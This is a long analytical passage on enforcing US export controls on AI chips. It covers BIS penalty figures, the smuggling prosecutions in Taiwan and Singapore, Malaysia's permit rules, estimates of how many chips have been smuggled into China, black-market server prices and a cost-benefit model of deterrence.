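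BIS compares 2025 with 2024, a quiet year, rather than with the whole Biden administration. Seagate's $300 million penalty in 2023 and the $16 million total for 2024 bring the average over the administration's four years to at least $79 million a year, so 2025 was at most about four times as high. BIS also describes the $16 million as penalties "collected", but Seagate had four installments worth $60 million due in 2024, so the figure must refer to new penalties that BIS and the courts imposed.

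The 2025 total includes $108 million in civil penalties and $216 million in criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution. Two cases account for most of it:

- **Cadence.** BIS lists a civil penalty of $95.3 million and a criminal fine of $78.5 million, together 54 percent of the total.
- **Hansen Helicopters.** The company and its owner, John Walker, owed about $75 million, mostly forfeiture, in a case about helicopter parts sent to the Philippines. The charges that BIS lists are for aircraft fraud, wire fraud, money laundering and using uncertified pilots and mechanics. None of them is for an export offense.

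These cases make up 77 percent of the total, or almost 90 percent if BIS counted the rest of Cadence's criminal penalty, about $39 million, which was presumably forfeiture. The remainder is $36 million to $75 million, two to five times the 2024 figure.

The civil penalties alone rose much less. BIS gives the same total, $108 million, for calendar 2025 and for the fiscal year that ended that September. Without Cadence, the total would be $12.8 million, compared with $10 million in 2024. The ten settlements add up to the fiscal-year total only if Cadence's penalty counts in full, including the half that BIS suspended until the company paid its criminal fine.

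Enforcement increased in 2025. Indictments from BIS cases rose 45 percent, from 112 to 162, and this count is better evidence of the increase than the penalty total, which one large company can distort. The Applied Materials settlement, which falls outside the 2025 figures, suggests that BIS now demands more in large cases. But the penalties are very little use for understanding chip smuggling, since nobody in the AI-chip cases had paid any of the money.

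Torres Trade Law reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has said too many businesses saw export controls as "a cost of doing business" until this administration changed that. Axelrod made almost the same claim about the Biden administration's penalties. Neither offered evidence beyond the penalties and, in Axelrod's case, the rise in disclosures.

### Companies pay and brokers go to prison

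Lin Chen received a four-month prison sentence in February 2025 for sending semiconductor manufacturing equipment to a listed Chinese company. A year later, Applied Materials admitted to completing 54 shipments of such equipment to SMIC and its subsidiaries. Nobody went to prison, and the company's penalty was about 1 percent of one year's revenue.

Denial orders differ in the same way. BIS banned a man from American exports for ten years after he was convicted of trying to send five handguns to Ghana, while Seagate and Applied Materials can keep exporting as long as they meet the terms of their settlements.

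The main defense of this difference is that criminal law punishes willful violations, and the companies' violations often weren't willful. Chen was convicted of a willful violation. Applied Materials had sought over a hundred licenses for SMIC and its subsidiaries, and BIS accepted in its order that the company had misunderstood the rules. Prosecutors would struggle to prove beyond reasonable doubt that its managers knew they were breaking the law. The brokers in the AI-chip cases, by contrast, allegedly forged documents and relabeled goods.

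Unlike a broker, a company also has records to hand over, a compliance program to improve and enough money to pay a penalty. A conviction or an active denial order could put thousands of employees who had no part in the decision out of work. BIS says that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible for the Applied Materials shipments no longer work at the company, which is at least some personal consequence.

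Critics can answer that a company with a compliance department can more easily claim that it misunderstood the rules. Applied Materials' staff produced a checklist and a legal theory that protected more than $100 million a year in sales. A small dealer who came up with a similar theory would have had no paperwork to show that he believed it. Shareholders also bear most of the cost of a corporate fine, so a manager who approves a doubtful shipment may face little personal risk.

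The defense is the more convincing argument in the case of Applied Materials, at least on the evidence BIS has published, but it is much weaker in the case of Cadence. Cadence pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and a company can conspire only through its people. The Justice Department described employees who knew about the listing and hid the customer's name, but its announcement named no individual defendant, possibly because some of those employees worked in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

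The Super Micro case shows that even executives at large manufacturers can be arrested. Liaw, the company's co-founder, has pleaded not guilty. If a jury convicts him, BIS and the Justice Department will have to decide whether to treat Super Micro as his victim or, like Cadence, as responsible for what its people did.

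## Prosecutions and controls in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia

American agents can't arrest suspects or search warehouses in Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. They can ask the local police to, but the police enforce local law, and breaking an American export rule is not in itself a crime in any of the three places. A dealer in Singapore who sent H100 servers to Shenzhen in 2024 could face a fine from BIS and an indictment in Texas without having broken any Singapore law.

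Prosecutors in Asia have therefore mostly looked for false statements by buyers. Anyone who buys advanced servers normally has to tell the seller who will use them and where, so a buyer who means to send them to China has to lie. Depending on the country, that lie can be fraud, forgery or a false customs declaration. It can also matter for extradition, because Singapore and Malaysia have extradition treaties with the United States but generally hand over a suspect only for conduct that is a crime in both countries.

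### The Keelung case

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port in northern Taiwan, charged nine people in a case involving 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. According to the Taipei Times (2026), false documents stated that the buyer would install the servers in Taiwan, but 74 allegedly went to China. If each held eight chips, those 74 servers had about as much computing power as 2,000 H100s.

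The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a server dealer on Nvidia's "white list" of approved customers. The fullest account of the indictment is *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Prosecutors say Flying Tiger's owner and general manager saw a chance to profit from reselling servers and, in February 2025, arranged to control a company in Japan that could serve as a transit point.

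White-listed customers still had to promise not to resell, and Nvidia and Super Micro staff had to inspect the site before approving a large order. From July 2025, a sales manager at Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary allegedly coached Flying Tiger on the review and asked an Nvidia manager surnamed Chang for an allocation of servers. A distributor placed the order and advanced the money so that Super Micro wouldn't check where Flying Tiger's money came from. On 8 September the general manager declared that Flying Tiger was the end user and would not export the servers to anyone under US sanctions.

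The inspectors came two days later. Flying Tiger allegedly passed off a data center's price quote as a lease, and the space it had rented couldn't have run 130 servers, which would draw nearly 2 megawatts. Prosecutors say Chang knew this and let the visiting colleagues believe everything was in order.

After the first two servers arrived, the original buyer couldn't pay, and the distributor's general manager introduced a Chinese customer. Sixteen servers went straight from Taiwan to China in January 2026, 50 went through Indonesia, and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers stopped the last 56, which were bound for Japan, and asked for a Taiwanese export permit. The exporter allegedly applied for one with fabricated documents, but the scheme was discovered before the trade agency granted the permit.

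Flying Tiger's two bosses made $21.2 million after paying for the servers, according to *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* in the Singapore newspaper 联合早报. That is a profit of about $287,000 per server, slightly more than the full price of an H100 server in the Earthmade indictment. The Super Micro managers allegedly received bonuses of about $63,000 and $84,000.

| Defendant | Alleged part | Sentence prosecutors want |
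|---|---|---|
| Chang, senior partner manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch | Got the order approved while hiding that Flying Tiger was short of funds and that a Chinese company was paying | 5 years |
| First Super Micro sales manager | Coached Flying Tiger on the review | 5 years |
| Second Super Micro sales manager | Found out about the Chinese sales and took a share of the profit | 5 years |
| Head of a trading company | Brought in a Chinese customer | 5 years |
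| Flying Tiger's general manager | Signed the false declaration | 3 years |
| Project manager at the data center | Made the rented space look genuine | 3 years |
| Exporter | Shipped the servers and faked the permit application | 18 months |
| Distributor's general manager | Bought the servers for Flying Tiger; has confessed | Leniency |

Taiwan has charged nine people over AI server exports to China. Eight face charges of breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth is charged over money allegedly taken from the distributor. Flying Tiger's owner is a fugitive. The maximum sentence is five years, according to Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

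Breach of trust means harming someone whose affairs you are supposed to look after. The alleged victims are therefore Nvidia and Super Micro, and prosecutors haven't accused either company of wrongdoing. Prosecutors say the scheme damaged both companies' reputations and share prices, and led to extra inspections and late deliveries for which the companies had to compensate customers. Defense lawyers could argue that the companies were paid for the 130 expensive servers they sold.

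Nvidia has also defended its manager, telling Bloomberg that a thorough investigation found no sign that the manager knew of the diversion, according to 聯合新聞網's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案輝達喊冤 基檢：輝達台灣張姓經理是放行核心人物*. Bloomberg also reported that Nvidia had asked Taiwanese officials for help, but the prosecutors say that no official contacted them about the case. A breach-of-trust charge is harder to prove when the alleged victim denies that it was betrayed, though Nvidia has its own reasons to prefer that account.

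The court held preparatory hearings in October and November 2026. At the second, the data-center manager denied guilt, compared the company's role to a landlord's, and said customers commonly move their servers, according to 聯合新聞網's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. No verdict has been reported.

### Why Taiwan didn't use its trade law

Forgery and breach of trust are odd charges for smuggling 74 servers. Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act punishes unlicensed exports of strategic goods with up to five years in prison, but only if the goods go to a "restricted area". For other destinations, the penalty is a fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million. China counts as a restricted area for 12 items, including machines for polishing silicon wafers, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI晶片輸中管制加嚴 經長：已著手修法會盡快處理*. The head of the trade agency said Taiwan had chosen those items to protect its industry's competitive lead.

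The largest fine, about $100,000, is roughly a third of the alleged profit on one Flying Tiger server. 呂 reports in *管制晶片走私中國 應增加罰則並管制軟體* that Ching-fu Lin, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, told a legislative hearing that Taiwan's control list doesn't include 3A090, the American category for advanced AI chips. Customs officers evidently relied on another entry when they demanded a permit for the last 56 servers.

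In October 2026 Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told Bloomberg that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced semiconductors to its control list, which would make it a crime under the trade act to send them to China without permission. Kung gave no date, according to 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). On 6 December the ministry said it was still working out the measures, according to 鉅亨網's *晶片禁運*.

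Some legislators want to go further with a bill that would punish unlicensed exports of specified chips to China with up to ten years in prison, a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, and confiscation of the proceeds. It would apply equally to goods sent through a third country, according to 聯合新聞網's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸？*, so it would cover the Indonesian route in the Keelung case. Lin argued that fines should rise with the value of the goods. Confiscating the proceeds would partly achieve this, but only if the government can find the money.

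### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore's case began with an anonymous tip. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. The next day prosecutors charged three men, Aaron Woon, Alan Wei and Li Ming, with fraud by false representation, which carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine or both.

K. Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, explained the theory of the case at a press conference on 3 March (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, and the servers had then gone to Malaysia. Investigators didn't know whether Malaysia was the final destination. If the buyers had lied in Singapore about where the servers were going, that was a crime there regardless of American law. Shanmugam said the case was unrelated to any evasion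 of US export controls, though the servers might contain chips subject to those controls.

Singapore was under suspicion partly because of how Nvidia reports its revenue. Customers there accounted for 18 percent of the total in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, but goods shipped to Singapore accounted for less than 2 percent, according to Yong in *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned*. Most of the gap comes from companies that use Singapore for invoicing, so the 18 percent is poor evidence of smuggling.

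The case has since grown to five people and six companies. Wei was chief executive of Aperia, a group of Singapore technology companies. Woon was its head of sales, and Jenny Lim, whom prosecutors charged in April 2026, was its chief financial officer. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, between November 2023 and February 2025 they allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li allegedly told Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out.

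On 13 November 2026 prosecutors in Singapore charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 money-laundering offenses. Two companies where Shi held senior posts, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, had acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*. The charges treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud. If prosecutors can prove the sales, they will have evidence that Aperia was not the end user, without having to trace any of the servers to China.

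The 917 servers were worth more than US$100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. That averages around $109,000 each, well under half the price of an eight-chip H100 server, so many of the 917 may have held weaker chips or none. Singapore's authorities don't claim that every server contained Nvidia processors.

Police have also seized about S$1 million from bank accounts and blocked the sale of a house worth about S$55 million (US$42 million), on which Wei allegedly spent more than S$38 million in criminal proceeds. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, Wei's lawyers say that Wei and the Aperia companies will contest every charge, and they want the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" at the time. Reuters' *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* reported that the four people then charged had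 not entered pleas as of July 2026. Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. All the defendants are presumed innocent.

Officials have drawn only a loose link to Megaspeed. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) disclosed on 12 November 2026 that the investigation opened in February 2025 had included Megaspeed from the start. Police suspected the same kind of offense, false declarations about servers that went on to Malaysia. But no official has said that Aperia and Megaspeed did business together, and prosecutors haven't charged Megaspeed.

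In February 2026 police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for knowingly providing inaccurate information about her role and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in the country since the investigation began.

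### Malaysia's permits

Many of the servers in the American and Singaporean cases passed through Malaysia. On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of US origin needed a permit and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The ministry relied on the "catch-all" clause of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which can cover goods that are not on the country's control list if the exporter knows or suspects that someone will misuse them.

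The permit requirement gives Malaysian police grounds to pursue their own case. It did not exist in March 2024, when a co-conspirator in the Earthmade case allegedly told a Malaysian official that 27 servers had gone on to China. Sending the same servers from Kuala Lumpur to China without a permit would now break Malaysian law, and investigators wouldn't need to prove that anyone lied to the manufacturer.

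The permit does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia and serve Chinese customers over the internet. In November 2026 the government announced disclosure duties for data centers, which address that business more directly but, like BIS's own customer checks, will work best on honest operators.

### Why governments cooperate, and why they hold back

Sovereignty is the most obvious obstacle. Singapore says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. A small trading state has good reason for this position, since China also has export controls and could ask Singapore to enforce them too.

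Economic interests also matter to these governments. Malaysia has attracted a lot of data-center investment, some of it from Chinese companies, and China is its largest trading partner. When BIS announced new license requirements for Southeast Asia in November, Singapore asked Washington how legitimate companies could keep getting AI hardware, according to unwire.hk's *美國堵中國遠程租用 AI 算力漏洞 新加坡等 5 國晶片出口須申請許可* (2026). Taiwan has more political reason to restrict China, but its companies do business there and could face Chinese retaliation. Wang Guo-chen, a researcher at a Taiwanese economic institute, told the same legislative hearing that Taiwan shouldn't fear retaliation because China's earlier bans had limited effect.

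However, all three governments want American chips and good relations with Washington, and American pressure seems to have led them to tighten their rules. In early July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department was drafting restrictions on AI chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia announced its permit requirement ten days later. In a trade agreement signed in February 2026, Taiwan promised to align its controls with American ones, including the foreign direct product rule, and to set up effective criminal enforcement, according to 聯合新聞網's *出口管制擬升級？*.

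American pressure explains the prosecutions less well. Singapore acted on an anonymous tip and says no foreign government asked it to. The Keelung case grew out of a Taiwanese coast guard investigation. After the first arrests, prosecutors said they had acted independently of the American investigation of Super Micro's co-founder, though they had not yet established whether the two cases were connected, according to 聯合新聞網's *在台買搭載輝達高階AI晶片伺服器再轉賣中港澳 基檢聲押3嫌*. Both governments had their own reasons to act, because companies that deceive suppliers make it harder for honest local buyers to get servers.

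The November license requirements may weaken governments' incentive to cooperate, because BIS put Malaysia and Singapore on the list even though Malaysia had introduced permits and Singapore had brought charges. BIS can still reward cooperation when it reviews individual license applications.

Singapore also complains that it gives the United States much more help than it receives. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, but Singapore says it first learned of American interest in the company on 24 June 2025, the day of the BIS inspection. By then its own police had been investigating Megaspeed for four months. The police wanted information from Super Micro, which they say cooperated only to a limited extent. They asked the American authorities for help in July 2025 and repeatedly from September, and say they have received little.

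The Justice Department declined to comment on the complaint beyond pointing to its Super Micro prosecution, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. That prosecution may be the explanation. American investigators were probably building the case against Liaw in the summer of 2025, and sharing Super Micro's records abroad could have alerted the suspects. Investigators have had less reason for secrecy since the arrests in March 2026, and will have even less once Liaw's trial makes much of the evidence public.

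## Does enforcement reduce smuggling?

The United States, Taiwan and Singapore have charged 30 people and several companies in cases over AI chips and servers. Whether this has worked depends on whether success means keeping chips out of China, making smuggled chips more expensive, or punishing the people who move them. Courts have punished very few people so far. Smuggled servers have become much more expensive since the Super Micro arrests of March 2026. Nobody knows how many chips still get through, and the main estimates stop at the end of 2025.

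These measures don't always move together. A higher price suggests that smuggling has become harder, but it also makes smuggling more profitable. Washington can also reduce smuggling by licensing the same chips for sale to China, but then more of them reach the country.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

Later estimates of chip smuggling build on one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers moved about 140,000 controlled chips into China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

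The researchers modeled two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in other countries and ship them on. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from server makers and divert part of what they buy. The researchers didn't know how many fronts existed or how much each one bought, so they gave every unknown a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible totals.

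A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This is weak evidence, because sellers can advertise chips they don't have, and several may advertise the same ones.

*Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a larger estimate. It estimates that smugglers had moved computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic divided by the H100's. One B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, counts as about 2.5 H100e.

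By Epoch AI's count, the number of chips smuggled rose by about two-thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000. Their total computing power tripled because smugglers had moved on to Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips. American agents made their first arrests in an AI-chip case in 2025, so this growth is weak evidence about whether prosecutions work.

Epoch AI estimated total smuggling in two ways and blended the results. The first method added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, discounted for false or exaggerated allegations, and scaled up for undiscovered cases. It gave a median of 530,000 H100 equivalents. The second multiplied the number of resellers in China by what each probably sells in a year, and gave 700,000.

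Two cases, Super Micro (141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000), account for 89 percent of the roughly 282,000 H100 equivalents allegedly diverted. Prosecutors valued the Super Micro servers that reached China in the spring of 2025 at $510 million, but the indictment also alleges that most of Company-1's orders went there, so Epoch AI used a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.

The Megaspeed figure is less certain. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's inspectors found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The remaining chips, roughly 50,000, could be in China, or they could have been in transit or at a site the inspectors didn't visit. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

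Epoch AI acknowledges that the scaling-up is a guess. It assumed that journalists and investigators had found about a quarter of the diverted chips, partly because studies suggest detection rates of 25 percent for tax evasion and 33 percent for corporate fraud. If 200,000 of the alleged H100e actually reached China, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and 2 million at 10 percent.

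The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives an estimate of 452,000 H100 equivalents through 2025, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million. The Super Micro indictment alone raised its median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000.

These three estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI used parts of the CNAS model for its resale estimate. ChinaTalk also counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100 equivalents, although some were older A100s. Under Epoch AI's conversion, the total is about 103,000 H100 equivalents.

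### Lower and higher figures

In July 2025, US officials believed about 25,000 restricted chips had reached China, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarized in RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). People familiar with the American investigations told Bloomberg they doubted any network could smuggle more than 100,000. The officials' estimate of 25,000 now looks much too low. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, that scheme alone sent China about 14,000 chips in a few weeks of spring 2025, assuming eight-chip servers at $282,000 each.

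The research nonprofit C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million, between 2023 and 2025. These figures include only what C4ADS could document, and they are very low minimums because few smugglers describe the goods accurately in customs data.

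The Information reported in November 2026 that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, most of them H100s and H200s. *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion of Nvidia AI*, a Tom's Hardware summary of the report, describes a network of companies that made purchases worth about $7.5 billion and centered on Shanghai Century Litong, a data-center operator linked to Huang's family. If the report is right, this one network moved about half of all the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate.

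The figure of 240,000 is hard to reconcile with the inspections. Megaspeed imported about 136,000 chips, and Nvidia found most of them abroad, so most of the 240,000 would have had to come from other suppliers. The report says Century Litong did have other sources. But it counts $4.6 billion of imports through Megaspeed and another $2 billion through its subsidiary Speedmatrix, whose purchases may already be included in the $4.6 billion.

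There is firmer evidence that some very advanced equipment got through. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports that Bloomberg found loan filings listing an Nvidia GB300 rack, with 72 Blackwell chips, as collateral at a Shanghai data center linked to Huang. A serial number in the filings matched a rack made by the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Nobody has established how it got there. Reuters separately found records of up to 764 servers and modules, valued at $270 million, that companies linked to Huang had financed in China. Those records don't show whether the chips inside were restricted, according to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*, so the $270 million shouldn't be counted as smuggled goods.

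Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on indictments or gray-market interviews. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of H100 servers at the Earthmade price, it would represent about 90,000 chips. Countries often record transit goods differently, so some of the gap is probably unrelated to smuggling. But the figures cover only one route, so they miss any chips smuggled by others.

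### Smuggled chips and China's other sources

ChinaTalk set smuggling beside the other ways in which Chinese companies get computing power. Its estimates, in H100e, run to roughly the end of 2025:

| Source | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports since 2020 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
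| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Smuggled chips make up about 16 percent of this total. Epoch AI puts the share at roughly a third, partly because it estimates more smuggling and partly because it leaves out rented chips. CNAS's median estimate of 10 percent covers only the training capacity that China acquired in 2024. These percentages are shares of different totals, so they aren't directly comparable.

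Measuring in H100e also distorts the comparison. China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia weakened to meet the rules, and these count as only 224,000 H100e. But the H20 has unusually fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it arguably beats the H100 at running trained models. Chinese chips, on the other hand, may perform worse than their specifications suggest.

Rented computing power is the largest and least certain item in the table. Until November 2026 much of this business was lawful, or at least its operators thought so. ChinaTalk seems too pessimistic in doubting that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs, since a training run needs fast connections among the chips but not to the customer. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in the summer of 2026 that the Chinese AI developer Moonshot AI had used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand,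 according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

The values in the charged cases can't simply be added to these estimates. Epoch AI's list already includes Super Micro's servers. The Financial Times found more than $1 billion of smuggled chips on sale in China in mid-2025, many of them in Super Micro machines, and some may be the same servers. The gap in the Malaysian trade data may include them a third time. Epoch AI's list doesn't include the Earthmade case, which prosecutors announced after the list was published. At $282,000 a server, the alleged $300 million comes to about 8,500 chips, or less than 2 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate.

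Legal sales can also outgrow smuggling quickly. By May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 chips for China, nearly twice the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in two years, although Nvidia and AMD had delivered only a fraction of the approved chips.

### What smuggled servers cost

In mid-2025, smuggled chips seem to have been easy to buy in China. Dealers were selling racks of eight B200s for 3 million to 3.5 million yuan, about 50 percent above the American price, according to Bug's *Milijardu dolara Nvidijinih čipova u Kini i nakon izvoznih kontrola*, a Croatian report on a Financial Times investigation. The price had fallen from 4 million yuan in May.

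The newer B300 sold at an even smaller premium over its American price. In late 2025 a server with eight of them sold in China for about 4 million yuan (roughly $570,000), about 14 percent more than the American price of about $500,000, even though nobody could legally ship it there without a license. By then agents had arrested the defendants in the first three American cases, apparently with little effect on the price.

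By April 2026 the price of the same server in China had jumped to about 7 million yuan ($1 million), against $550,000 in the United States, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, which carries a Reuters report. The premium had risen from 14 percent to about 80 percent. The report's four industry sources linked the scarcity to the prosecution of Super Micro's co-founder in March.

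Prices kept rising after that. In *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, Thubron cites a later Financial Times finding of prices above 8 million yuan. In *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, James (2026) reported in June that servers with A100s, a five-year-old chip, had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, and that buyers were adapting gaming cards for AI work. An A100 server has about a third of the computing power of an H100 server, so people who pay that much for one probably can't get anything better.

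This price increase in China is the best available evidence that enforcement has had an effect, but demand rose at the same time. Several Chinese AI companies reported that use of their models had grown six- or sevenfold between December and March, and the long dispute over H200 licenses pushed some buyers toward the B300. Either lower supply or higher demand can double a price, and the reports don't separate the two. The American price rose by only 10 percent over the same months, so worldwide demand is an unlikely explanation, but demand within China could account for a good part of the increase.

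The price increase is also weak evidence that smuggling has fallen, because smugglers could be moving as many servers as before and charging more for the risk. James attributes the increase partly to a customs freeze, so American prosecutions may not be its only cause.

Buyers still seem able to get chips in small orders. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, or about $61,500 each, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). The university does military research and has been on the Entity List since 2001. In the Operation Gatekeeper case, Hsu had agreed to pay an average of about $23,000 a chip for a mix of H100s and H200s. The university's supplier may have smuggled the two chips or bought them from someone who had imported them under a license. Either way,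 the university paid far more than an American customer would.

### Is a smuggler likely to be caught?

Prosecutors hope to deter people they will never arrest. For this to work, smugglers must expect to be caught and must believe the rule will last long enough to be enforced. The punishment must also outweigh the profit, and others must not quickly replace the networks that agents break up.

Public evidence on how likely smugglers are to be caught is poor. Epoch AI's 25 percent figure is an assumption, and it includes chips that only journalists have found, most of which have not led to charges. Cases also often take more than two years to reach an arrest.

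A long scheme carries more risk than a single sale. If each shipment has a 5 percent chance of exposing the smuggler, the chance of exposure is 40 percent over ten shipments (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64 percent over twenty. One arrest can also expose years of earlier deals, because investigators get the smuggler's phones and bank records. Someone planning to move $300 million of servers should therefore worry much more than a trader who makes one sale.

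Many smugglers may be like that trader. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told The Wire China that quite a lot of people smuggle opportunistically, often through a legitimate trading company that discovers how profitable the chips are. In Operation Gatekeeper, a Massachusetts vendor also sent chips to the warehouse where workers were relabeling Hsu's, but prosecutors had not charged it. Resellers in China have even less to fear, since selling the chips there is legal.

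### Does the punishment outweigh the profit?

Suppose a smuggler gains G if nobody catches him and loses L if somebody does, and that the chance of being caught is p. Smuggling pays on average if

(1 − p) × G > p × L, which is the same as p < G ÷ (G + L).

If G and L are equal, smuggling pays unless the chance of being caught is above one in two.

The 27-server order in the Earthmade indictment cost $7.6 million. If the servers sold in China at the mid-2025 premium of 50 percent, the gain was $3.8 million before freight and other people's shares. Nothing public shows what Lui allegedly earned.

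The loss from being caught is harder to estimate. Here, each year in prison counts as a loss of $500,000, which is high for most small traders, and the government is assumed to take back the whole gain. If the smuggler bought the servers with his own money and agents seize them on the way, he loses another $7.6 million. If the Chinese customer paid in advance, the customer bears that loss. The table shows how high the chance of being caught must be to make smuggling unprofitable.

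| Prison sentence | Customer paid in advance | Smuggler paid for the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 88% | 32% |
| 4 years | 66% | 28% |
| 20 years | 28% | 18% |

The rows correspond roughly to the one reported sentence in an AI-chip case, the guideline range for an early guilty plea at the higher starting level, and the maximum for one ECRA count. If customers put up the money, even a smuggler who is sure to get four years if caught is deterred only if they think the chance of being caught is above two in three. Customers paid up front in at least some cases, including Operation Gatekeeper.

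Seizing goods matters more than sentence length when the smuggler has his own money at stake. For a smuggler who faces one year in prison, having to pay for the servers lowers the threshold from 88 to 32 percent. Raising the sentence to twenty years lowers it further, to 18 percent. But agents can only seize servers they find in time. In Gatekeeper they seem to have stopped most of the chips. By Epoch AI's reading of the plea agreement, 1,776 of roughly 7,000 probably reached China. In the Super Micro case, the servers were gone before anyone was arrested.

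The results change a lot with the assumptions:

- A broker who gets only 5 percent of the profit, about $190,000, faces the same four years. For him smuggling stops paying once the chance of being caught passes 9 percent.
- With $300 million of servers and the same premium, the profit is $150 million, and four years in prison hardly counts against it. The threshold is 99 percent. Since the guidelines' starting level ignores the value of the goods, prison deters the biggest smugglers least, and only forfeiture grows with the scheme.
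- If the government never recovers the money, because the smuggler has moved it abroad, he comes out $1.8 million ahead even after a four-year sentence. Smuggling then pays even for someone who is certain to be caught.
- For a buyer in Shenzhen whom no American court can reach, L is close to zero.

The rise in prices also weakens deterrence. At late 2025 prices, a smuggler facing a four-year sentence would gain about $1.9 million from 27 B300 servers paid for by the customer. Smuggling them was worthwhile only if the chance of being caught was below 49 percent. At April 2026 prices, the gain was about $12 million and the threshold was 86 percent. If the odds of being caught had stayed the same, smuggling would have become far more attractive. The price stayed high for months, which suggests that new smugglers couldn't easily get the servers or thought the risk had grown at least as fast as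 the reward.

Some smugglers plainly don't weigh the risks as carefully as all this reasoning requires. The men in the Georgia case allegedly discussed their plans in a WhatsApp group that they never deleted. People who think they won't be caught give little thought to the sentence they could receive.

### Can others replace a broken network?

Small dealers are easy to replace. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips online, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell them. Hsu changed his route after agents detained the Atlanta shipment but did not arrest him.

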